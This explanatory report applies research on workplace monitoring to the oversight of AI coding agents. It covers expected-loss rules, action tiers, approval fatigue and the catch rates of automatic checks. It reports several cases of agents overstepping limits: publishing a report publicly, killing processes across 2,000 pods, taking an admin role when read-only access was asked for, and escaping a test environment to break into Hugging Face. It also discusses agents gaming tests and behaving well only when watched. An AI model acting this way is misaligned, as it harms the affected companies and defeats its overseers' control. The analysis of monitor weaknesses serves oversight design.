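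Their 2020 analysis also found a small positive link (0.11) between monitoring and task performance, but no link when the monitoring had no stated purpose. The team's enlarged 2023 version found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, which agrees with Siegel and colleagues. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both teams searched much the same literature.

### Fraud, theft and a factory floor

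*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment at a company that raised donations by telephone. Callers earned more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company checked for false pledges, and the researchers varied the share it appeared to catch.

A significant fraction of the callers cheated more when the risk of being caught fell, as agency theory predicts. A substantial proportion did not respond at all. The difference was related to how well callers thought the company treated them in general. This is awkward for an employer, because the callers who need watching do the same job in the same room as those who don't.

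Pierce and colleagues studied 392 restaurants in five chains that installed software to send managers a weekly report naming servers who had apparently stolen. The vendor installed the software in an order that depended on its own schedule and travel, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting. With the software, identifiable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%.

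The rise in revenue was more than a hundred times the fall in identifiable theft. Some of that rise may have come from a fall in theft that the software never flagged, since it reported only cases too blatant to explain away. But servers' hourly sales and tips both rose, which suggests that they put more effort into selling and service. Most of the gain came from the same people behaving differently. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a report about them, so managers were probably not firing many. Servers live largely on tips, and Pierce and colleagues think the gains in sales and service probably depended on that. A salaried programmer who stops misusing company time has no comparable reason to put in more effort.

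Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a factory in southern China that was then the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world. Managers could see across production floors the length of several football fields, and coloured hats marked everyone's role. Three of Bernstein's students, all born in China, took jobs on the lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. In about 800 hours of observation, the students found that workers used codes and other laborious methods to hide what they were doing whenever someone was watching. Some of what they hid was useful, such as small experiments with faster ways of working.

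Bernstein then ran an experiment in which curtains screened some production lines from view. Workers on a line could still see one another, and the factory still counted each line's output. Even this modest group privacy raised the lines' performance significantly, and the improvement lasted. Bernstein calls the result a paradox because more watching gave managers a less accurate picture. Older factory studies contain similar stories. In one, managers ordered to carry out surprise inspections telephoned department heads beforehand with the time and route.

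The restaurant software reported only a few indefensible acts by servers. The open factory floor exposed everything workers did, including harmless departures from the official method, so they had to spend effort on looking correct. Siegel and colleagues drew a related distinction when they excluded studies of electronic hand-washing monitors in hospitals, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour while most jobs consist of many. Monitoring seems to work best when it targets one clearly defined act that everyone agrees is wrong or necessary. The average results for overall performance are consistent with this, though the studies weren't designed to test it.

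### Trust and delegation

Managers who distrust people can also respond by making more decisions themselves. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) studied whether headquarters or plant managers made decisions about investment, hiring, production and sales at almost 4,000 firms in 12 countries. Firms with headquarters in regions where people generally trust one another left significantly more of these decisions to plant managers, and they were also larger. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in delegation to trust.

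High-trust regions may differ in other ways, such as education or law, so the researchers compared subsidiaries of multinational companies. A Swedish company's subsidiary in California would typically have more freedom than a French company's subsidiary there, because trust is higher in Sweden than in France. Companies also delegated more when trust between the home and host countries was higher. To get closer to a causal effect, the researchers used religious similarity between countries to predict trust, assuming that it affects delegation only through trust. That assumption is debatable, but the pattern held under several other controls.

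Their model explains why distrust would keep firms small. A chief executive has a fixed amount of time, and every problem that a plant manager passes up to her uses some of it. If *n* is the number of plants, *s* the share of problems each plant passes up, and *h* the share of her time that one plant's problems would take if she handled all of them, then

*n* × *s* × *h* = 1.

If handling all of a plant's problems would take 5% of an executive's time and the plant's managers refer a fifth of them to her, she can run 100 plants. If she trusts the managers less and insists on seeing two-fifths, she can run 50. Bloom and colleagues note that strict monitoring or strong incentives could also lead plant managers to act correctly, but argue that trust may have an effect beyond these.

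### Which findings apply to AI agents

The arithmetic of delegation applies to agents almost unchanged, because it depends on the supervisor's time and not on the subordinate's feelings. Suppose an engineer has 400 minutes a day for answering agents' questions, each agent takes 100 actions a day, and each question takes two minutes. If the agents ask about every action, she can supervise two of them. If they ask about one action in twenty, she can supervise forty. Bloom and colleagues allow that a chief executive may distrust a plant manager's ability and not his honesty, since even a well-trained manager can make mistakes. Most people distrust coding agents for a similar reason.

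Present evidence does not show that the hidden cost of control applies to AI agents. The explanation that fits Falk and Kosfeld's workers is that they took the choice to control them as an insult, and nobody has shown that agents do this. Checks can still hurt an agent's work in more mechanical ways. An agent that has to stop forty times during the billing repair finishes later, and one without access to the error logs may guess at the cause. A company that suspects its warnings make an agent perform worse can test this by running the same tasks with and without them, which is far easier than running such a test on its staff.

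Deterrence does not carry over well to agents either, which weakens the case for light checking. The threat of losing a job can keep a server honest on the 99 bills that nobody checks. An agent has no wages or job to lose, so a check stops only the error it finds. In the earlier example, an agent makes 200 changes a month, four of them harmful. A perfect reviewer who reads a random tenth of the changes will stop one harmful change every two and a half months on average, and the agent will go on making the others at the same rate. Sampling is still a good way to estimate how often the agent errs, and the team can use what it learns to improve the agent's instructions or narrow its access.

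An agent with aims of its own would be the exception, because it might behave well only while it expected someone to check. It would resemble the callers who cheated more once the risk of detection fell, although its motive might be less obvious than theirs.

Bernstein's finding also applies differently to software agents. Watching people closely did harm partly because it made them hide things. Recording every command an agent runs costs little and embarrasses nobody, provided the record is only about the agent.

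### An agent's log is also a record of its user

A company that keeps a log to watch an agent usually puts its staff under electronic monitoring too. A log of the billing repair contains the programmer's instructions, her later edits and the time she took to answer each request. A manager who opened it could see that she asked the agent to explain a scheduling command she was supposed to know, that she approved 31 of its 40 requests within three seconds each, and that there was no activity between one and three in the afternoon.

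Records of how employees use AI agents are easy to produce. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code described a monitoring feature that companies could turn on to record each permission decision and whether the user had accepted or rejected the action. By default it recorded the length of users' prompts but not the text, which administrators could choose to include.

Ravid and colleagues rank kinds of monitoring by how invasive they are, and they place information about task performance at the less invasive end. The number of an agent's changes that a programmer accepts is information of that kind. Reading her prompts is closer to reading her private mail, because they can include half-formed ideas, complaints about a colleague and admissions of ignorance. Staff who know that managers read their prompts may well ask the agent fewer naive questions, or put them to a chatbot on a personal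 phone.

Some employers already judge staff by their use of AI. In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that the head of Microsoft's developer division had told managers to consider employees' use of internal AI tools when assessing their performance. In August 2025 *TechCrunch* reported that Coinbase's chief executive had fired engineers who, without good reason, had not started using AI coding tools by a deadline. Neither report is a study of the effects. But an employer who counts use gives people a reason to run agents on tasks that do not need them, which adds to the work someone else must check. It also leaves staff without a good choice if their managers trust them less when they use AI.

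The logs of review times and missed errors described in the previous section are also a way of monitoring reviewers. But a company needs them to judge how well its checks work, and logs can also protect staff. If an agent bills customers twice, the log may show that the programmer told it to use the test database and that it used the live one. Without the log, she would probably be blamed.

Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2017) advise employers who monitor staff to be open about it, restrict it to behaviour at work, and use it for learning and development instead of deterrence. The findings on transparency give reasonable support to the advice on openness. Restricting monitoring to behaviour at work fits the findings on invasiveness, but that limit is loose when an agent's log captures nearly everything a programmer types.

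There is little evidence on how monitoring for development affects employees. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to say whether it is less stressful or less harmful to satisfaction than other monitoring. Ravid and colleagues had only three samples on how it affects attitudes, and their estimate was compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. Monitoring with feedback was also associated with more stress and less satisfaction, which is a reason for managers to be cautious about turning agent logs into weekly personal coaching reports.

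A company can get most of what it needs from its logs without using them to assess anyone. Team-level figures are usually enough to measure the cost and value of checks, and they preserve the kind of group privacy that helped in the phone factory. Names are necessary when an investigator must trace a command after something has gone wrong. The company can store the names where managers cannot browse them, open them only for a recorded incident, and delete them after a fixed period. It also makes sense to keep the figures out of performance targets, because monitoring looked worse for job satisfaction when people had targets to meet.

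In some places the employer cannot settle these questions alone. German law gives works councils, which represent employees within a company, a say over technical devices that monitor staff's behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to software capable of such monitoring even if the employer does not intend to use it that way, so an agent that logs prompts by user would very likely be covered.

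## Deciding which agent actions are worth checking

The team in the worked example learned from its log that checking database commands was worth the cost and checking edits to comments was not. A company that has just started using agents has no such log, and even a long log contains few of the worst accidents. The company can still decide what to check by comparing the cost of each check with the loss it would prevent on average.

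### The expected-loss rule

Suppose the billing agent asks to run a command. Let *p* be the chance that the command is harmful, *d* the catch rate, and *L* the loss that the company avoids if the reviewer stops a harmful command. A check saves money only if the command is harmful and the reviewer notices, so it saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. If *c* is the full cost of the check, it is worth making when

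*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Checking a command costs more than the reviewer's time. If she earns $60 an hour and reads for one minute, her time costs $1. The programmer who is waiting loses half a minute of work, worth another 50 cents. The reviewer will also sometimes stop harmless commands. If she does this once in fifty checks, and each false alarm takes $25 of someone's time to sort out, that adds 50 cents per check, bringing the total to $2.

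Checking an agent's action often prevents a smaller loss than it seems to. If the agent deletes a file that the company backs up every night, the loss is the time it takes to restore the file and redo a day's edits. If automated tests would catch a faulty edit an hour later, a reviewer who catches it now prevents only the problems it would cause in that hour.

Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful and each check costs $2. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful commands, checking is worthwhile when the loss from a harmful command would exceed 2 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9), or about $2,200. If they catch 15%, the loss must exceed about $13,300. The lower catch rate is realistic, since paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

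The worse the reviewers are, the fewer actions are worth showing them, even though the actions are just as dangerous. A company with poor reviewers should look for a better or cheaper check before it gives up on checking. An automatic check that cost one cent and caught 90% of harmful commands would pay for itself whenever the loss exceeded about $11.

The cost of checking also depends on how often a decision comes up. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of a whole case, such as one invoice, from how many times the agent reaches each kind of decision and whether it decides alone or asks a person. If an invoice involves ten decisions, each costing 10 cents when the agent decides and $2 when a person does, sending all ten to a person costs $20, while sending only two costs $4.80. The paper adds a penalty for errors the agent makes on its own, so the cheapest policy depends on what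 those errors cost.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Nobody can do this calculation for every command, so a company has to sort actions into groups beforehand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Most companies need to ask only whether they can undo the action, whether it reaches anyone outside the organization, and how large the loss could be.

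Reversibility determines when the check should happen. If a company can easily undo an action, such as a change to a database that it can restore from last night's copy, it can check afterwards without delaying anyone. For an action it cannot undo, such as emailing 8,000 customers, a check helps only if it comes beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking a person about an irreversible action the agent has already taken is "notification rather than control". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing an action requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist.

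| Tier | Which actions belong in it | Examples for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow freely | Easy to undo, confined to the agent's workspace, trivial loss | Reading error logs, running tests, overwriting a scratch file |
| Allow and sample afterwards | Possible to undo with some work, confined to the company | Editing code on a separate branch, updating internal notes |
| Check first | Hard to undo, or affecting live systems or outsiders | Changing the live database, sending corrected bills |
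| Forbid | The risk that remains after a check outweighs the benefit | Copying customer records to an outside site, switching off logs |

The last tier needs its own calculation, because the expected-loss rule only compares checking with not checking. Even after a check, an average loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* remains. Suppose that letting the agent send customer records to an outside service would save $20 of staff time, that 1% of such transfers would be harmful, and that a harmful one would cost $1 million. A check that catches 90% of harmful transfers would reduce the average loss from $10,000 to $1,000 per transfer, but that is still far more than the $20 saved, so the transfers are not worth allowing even with the check.

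An organization can forbid an agent to take an action and still let people take it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most approval prompts, has a category of "hard denies" that the check should never approve, such as sending code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic has used a severity scale that could help a company sort agent actions into tiers. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scores reflect how reversible an action is and how large its effects are. A company could choose an example from its own systems for each level.

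A company can also reduce the delays caused by the check-first tier. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the result of the action awaiting approval. While a reviewer considers the change to the live database, the billing agent could keep writing tests and documentation, but it would have to wait to generate new bills.

### Three actions that an automatic check stopped

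Anthropic describes three actions by its own staff's agents that its automatic check stopped.

In the first case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. Publishing the report this way belongs in the forbidden tier because anyone could have copied it before the company took it down.

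In the second case, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units that run software on shared servers). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors that were training AI models. Killing its own stuck process is routine for an agent, but killing processes across 2,000 pods should need approval. The tier therefore has to depend on how much an action affects as well as on the type of command.

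The third case began when a user asked for read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An administrator can withdraw a role in seconds, but it may be impossible to undo what someone does with it in the meantime. Granting permissions therefore belongs in the check-first tier.

The cases also show why a list of approved commands is a weak basis for tiers. Uploading a report, for example, can be harmless or serious depending on where it goes. Anthropic's check now determines whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted before allowing the upload.

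Anthropic chose these successes to support a product it sells, and it does not estimate how much damage the actions would have done. At Gusto, one of its customers, the check had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but some of those blocks may have been false alarms, which would count towards *c*.

### Why unverified work may grow

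Suppose every company applied the rule sensibly. As agents improved, the amount of unchecked work could still grow, because checks cost money and the work itself gets cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of this process. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience of the person checking

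The second formula includes the time until the outcome is known because the person who approves the work is responsible until then. A programmer learns in milliseconds that code does not compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. An experienced person can judge the likely outcome sooner.

Companies automate a task when that costs less than a worker's wage, and they can afford to verify it when the cost fits their verification budget. Tasks therefore fall into four zones, depending on whether companies would automate them and whether they can afford to verify them.

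| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose companies can afford to verify 40% of tasks, spread evenly across all levels of difficulty. If agents can cheaply do the easiest 30% of tasks, then 12% of all tasks fall in the safe zone, where companies can afford to verify the agents' work, and 18% fall in the runaway risk zone, where they can't. If computing power triples and agents can do 90% of tasks, both zones triple, to 36% and 54%. Companies may automate the unsafe tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk.

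Catalini and colleagues also expect verification to become more expensive, because people learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks, and agents take over those tasks first. In the simplest version of the model, if people do half as much routine work and no training replaces it, their experience eventually halves and the cost of verifying doubles. If a company stops hiring junior accountants because an agent prepares the bills, in ten years it may have nobody who can spot an incorrect bill.

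Using AI to check AI would get around the shortage of experienced people, but Catalini and colleagues think it creates false confidence. If the agent and the checker have similar blind spots, the checker will miss errors that the agent makes. A company that measured its checker on ordinary errors would then overestimate the rule's *d* for the errors that matter.

The argument depends on verification staying expensive, which Catalini and colleagues assume but do not measure. They accept that some work, such as mathematical proofs, is easy to verify because a person can check the answer without understanding how the AI found it. Many business tasks can be set up in a similar way. For example, an accountant can compare new invoices with old ones without assessing the agent's code.

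Anthropic's experiment also counts against the assumption, because its automatic check did far better than the paid testers on the same commands. But the researchers planted those commands, so the experiment does not show how well the check catches mistakes that an agent and a checker built on similar AI models would both make. For now, the model is more useful for showing which tasks to hand over first, namely those whose results someone can easily confirm, than for predicting how much work will go unverified.

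### Why a worker may skip a check that the employer needs

Catalini and colleagues treat the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, an employee often decides whether to check the agent's work, and she may gain less from checking than her employer does. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model her choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. She can do the task herself, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

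Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with invented numbers. The worker does the task correctly 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A correct result is worth 8 points to her, and a wrong one costs her 6. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and it counts only 30% of the effort she spends, since she bears the rest. Consider a worker of average speed, for whom doing the task costs 2.5 points of effort. Applying the model's formulas to her gives these results:

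| The worker's choice | Chance of a correct result | Value to her | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegate without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check, catching 17% of the AI's errors | 69% | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegate and check, catching 58% of the AI's errors | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is bad at spotting errors catches 17% of them even with maximum effort, so she delegates without checking. The institution would prefer that she check, and would most prefer that she do the task herself. A worker who is good at spotting errors chooses to check, and both she and the institution do better than before AI.

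The expected-loss rule explains the difference. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and the weak checker catches a sixth of its errors. Each catch is worth 8 points to her after the effort of redoing the task, so the expected benefit of checking is 0.35 × 0.17 × 8, or about 0.5 points, which is less than the 1 point she gives up to check. Each catch is worth 18.75 points to the institution, so its expected benefit is about 1.1 points, which is more than the 0.3 it gives up. Her decision follows from applying the rule correctly to her own numbers, not from laziness or overconfidence.

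A better AI can make this worse. A fast worker, who spends only 1.25 points of effort on the task, does it herself when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she does slightly better by delegating, and if she is also a weak checker, she will not check its work. The institution's value then falls from 7.1 to 6.2, because an AI that is right 70% of the time has replaced a worker who is right 75% of the time. She switches completely and all at once because the model makes the gain from delegating proportional to how much she delegates. Adding a penalty to the model that rises steeply with delegation makes the change more gradual but does not remove the conflict of interest.

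Huang and colleagues suggest that institutions could reward checking directly when they can observe it. In their example, a reward of 0.2 points for full effort makes more workers check, but the weakest checkers still do not. Training people to find errors usually costs less in their model than training them to work faster. Raising the worker's bonus for correct results has mixed effects. Rewarding checking also requires the company to watch its reviewers, which can cause the problems described in the previous section, and some reviewers would probably collect the reward by leaving a file open without checking it.

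There is little direct evidence for the model. Huang and colleagues apply it to one clinician who read 38 patient cases both with and without AI help. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases fully right instead of 17. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI did harm. Huang and colleagues also present the exercise as a way of estimating the model's numbers, not as a test of the model.

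### When someone else bears the loss

A company that uses the rule will naturally count only the losses it has to pay for, so it can also skip checks that would be worthwhile for everyone affected. If it pays a tenth of the damage, a check that costs $2 and catches 90% of harmful actions is worthwhile for the company only when the total damage exceeds about $22,000, even though it would be worthwhile for everyone together at about $2,200.

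Customers with wrong bills may bear such losses, and so may other companies. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment while pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's reputation presumably suffered too, but Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI checked the agent.

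Catalini and colleagues show that companies verify too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of failures, and stop verifying altogether as their share approaches zero. Part of the benefit of verification also goes to other companies, which can use the tools and lessons from one company's checks. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails, which make a company pay for more of the harm or make that harm easier to price.

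*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorized task, such as gaming a performance test. The more capacity agents across the economy divert, the more likely a disaster is to destroy part of everyone's output. No single company affects that risk much, so each one ignores its own contribution.

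In Pinter's model, more verification alone may not help. If every company verifies more, wages rise, useful work by agents becomes less profitable, and some of the improvement disappears. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare, because agents divert less while useful output stays the same. To estimate the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the shared disaster as the main harm from too little checking today.

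*AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning, from a legal analysis of the human-oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, that an overseer can become a "liability sponge" who is blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of stopping. A reviewer inside a company may be in the same position, and the manager who requires her signature may feel protected even if she catches almost no failures. The expected-loss rule helps guard against such signatures because it gives them no value unless they stop a failure.

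### When the rule is hard to apply

The chance of harm is often unknown. But a company may not need to know it precisely, because it can calculate the break-even point, *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*), and ask only whether the true chance is likely to be higher. For a check that costs $2:

| Action | Loss avoided | Break-even chance of harm, 90% catch rate | Break-even chance of harm, 15% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
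| Edit to a code comment | $5 | 44% | Check never pays |
| Change to a test database | $500 | 1 in 225 | 1 in 38 |
| Change to the live billing database | $100,000 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 7,500 |

Few people would put the chance that an edit to a comment is harmful as high as 44%, or be confident that fewer than one in 45,000 changes to a live database is harmful. Only the middle row needs a careful estimate. A company can gradually get one from the agent's record, but it can't estimate the risk of planted instructions this way.

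People also disagree about which actions are risky. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers may agree more than these imitations did, but a company should expect some disagreement over its tiers.

The assumed size of the loss matters just as much. Turan assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 50 to a failure to stop the worst kind of dangerous action. At that ratio, an action is worth sending to a reviewer who never errs once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 2%. At a ratio of 500, the threshold would be 0.2%. Turan acknowledges that the ratio is a choice and that the results depend on it.

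Average loss is a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company. Suppose an action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss and the company has $3 million in reserves. The average loss is only $100 per action, but if agents take the action 1,000 times a year, the company has about a 1% chance each year of going bankrupt. A $2 review that catches 15% of the harmful cases prevents an average loss of $15, so it is worth the money, but it leaves 85% of the bankruptcy risk in place. The company would do better to forbid the action, insure against the loss, or change its systems so that no single action can do that much damage.

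The rule can also fail when many small harms have the same cause. Suppose the billing agent misreads a date format and overcharges 40,000 customers by $3 each. If the company applies the rule to each bill, a 0.1% chance of a $3 error doesn't justify a $2 check, so all the bills go out and customers are overcharged $120,000 in total. The company should apply the rule to the whole batch instead. If there is a 0.1% chance that the batch is wrong, the expected loss is $120, and reading ten bills for $20 is worthwhile if the reviewer has at least a one-in-six chance of noticing the error. The company should also apply the rule to a hundred agents as a group if they run on one model and follow the same instructions.

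### The case for checking nearly everything

Someone who favours strict checking can accept the expected-loss rule but deny that anyone can estimate the numbers it requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents are useful because they work out their own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do or every way they might fail. Testing agents on long tasks is also too expensive for most companies to do thoroughly, and people who review only the finished output miss errors. On this view, people have to supervise agents during the task.

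Anthropic's incidents support this argument. A sensible manager would assign a low tier to requests to save a report to an internal drive or grant read-only access to billing data, but both requests led to an action that could have done serious damage. A tier system works only if it flags the dangerous step when the agent reaches it.

The people who set the tiers are also likely to require too few checks. They see every delay a check causes, and a $2 check that finds nothing looks like waste. They do not see the accident that a missing check will allow until it happens, and the harm may fall on someone outside the company. An agent with aims of its own might also limit its harmful behavior to actions that nobody checks.

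Turan's results also give some support to strict checking. An automatic guard scored the risk of each of the 125 actions and sent the riskier ones to a person. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger AI model helped only slightly. But Turan had deliberately filled the set with ambiguous and disguised actions, so the guard would probably do better on ordinary work.

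These arguments make a good case for checking every action before it runs, and for having an agent stop by default when it reaches an action that nobody has classified. They make a weaker case for having a person read everything. In Turan's simulation, which assumes that reviewers tire, sending every action to a person let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. An automatic check does not tire, and at a cent per action a company can afford to run it on everything.

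The remaining disagreement is about how often automatic checks miss the same things as the agents they watch. If this is rare, people can concentrate on the few actions with large or irreversible consequences. Otherwise, a company needs different kinds of checks, such as fixed limits on what an agent can access, and more human review than its measured catch rates would seem to require. Anthropic, which has more reason than most to trust its own automatic check, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

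## Setting how often people must approve an agent's actions

The usual check for actions in the check-first tier is an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. A company then has to decide how many prompts one person should answer. The escalation rate is the share of an agent's actions that go to a person for a decision. At a higher rate, people review more harmful actions but also spend more attention on harmless ones.

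### How an approval prompt works

When a coding agent writes out a command, the program that hosts the agent checks it against permission rules before running it. Suppose the billing agent asks to run a script that recalculates the March invoices. If the rules require a person's approval, the program pauses the agent and shows the programmer the command. She can allow it once, tell the program not to ask again about similar commands, or refuse. If she refuses, the agent has to find another way or ask her what to do.

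The number of approval prompts depends heavily on the settings. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, a person using Claude Code in manual mode must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode a separate AI model makes most of these decisions.

Approval prompts often give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. The uninformative prompts showed the command but not its effect on the files, so a request to run a setup script looked routine whatever the script did.

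### Why people read later prompts less closely

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as approval prompts accumulate. Part of the decline is a reasonable inference rather than tiredness. Suppose a programmer starts with no idea how often the agent's requests are harmful. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, puts the chance that the next request is harmful at 1 in 7 after five harmless requests in a row, and at 1 in 102 after 100. Reading a request takes as long as before, but the expected benefit has fallen by a factor of about 15. The inference fails when the danger changes but the prompt looks the same, as when the agent moves from the test database to the live one.

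Attention also drops without any such reasoning. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them, and watched automation less closely when busy with something else. Programmers are usually busy with something else when approval prompts arrive. One told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

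Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real share is probably higher, because people tend to overstate their own diligence. Some may have become less careful because they had learned, correctly, that their agent seldom did anything dangerous.

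Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still often approve some actions without close review. Of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A command that deletes customers' records may leave no trace in the code, so a later code review could miss it.

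### Anthropic's test of people and an automatic check

The best measurement of approval fatigue with AI agents is one Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

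Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

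| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They refused 6, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

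Programmers at work may well be more attentive than these testers were. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. Someone responsible for a live billing database would probably read more closely. Anthropic also designed the test and sells the product that did best in it, and the obviously dangerous commands may have suited its check. The decline during a session could partly reflect who the testers were, because those who click through prompts fastest see the most prompts. This would exaggerate the effect of fatigue unless Anthropic randomized the position of the dangerous command.

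These doubts may not change the comparison, because the gap is so large. Even if real programmers were four times as good as the testers, they would catch about 54% of dangerous commands, far short of 89%.

### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's August article, and 93% according to its March article. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were harmful.

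Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of single commands. The higher rate is better evidence that they can say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command, and a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach. The difference between the two rates therefore overstates how much more attention users give to plans.

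Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

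This comparison was not randomized, since users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so people who used it may have been doing riskier work. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The result is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it does not establish that switching modes cuts serious harm by more than half.

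Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Administrators of enterprise accounts would get an email before their organization's default changed. In Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless a user or administrator has chosen otherwise. A company that has never discussed how many approval prompts its staff should answer may therefore find that a software update has removed most of them.

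### What the automatic check misses

An automatic check has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Anthropic published figures on this trade-off on 25 March 2026, when a fast filter and a slower review made up the check. The filter gave a yes or no and blocked whenever it was in doubt. The slower review then reconsidered whatever the filter had flagged. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached:

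| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. Adding the slower review avoids about 810 false alarms but lets through about one more harmful action. If a person had to check every false alarm, at $25 of staff time each, the 810 would cost about $20,000. The slower review would then be worthwhile unless a harmful action typically cost more than that.

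In auto mode, most false alarms are much less disruptive, because the blocked agent usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But at the fast filter's false alarm rate, a long session would reach twenty blocks after about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 when the slower review is included. A check that strict would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove.

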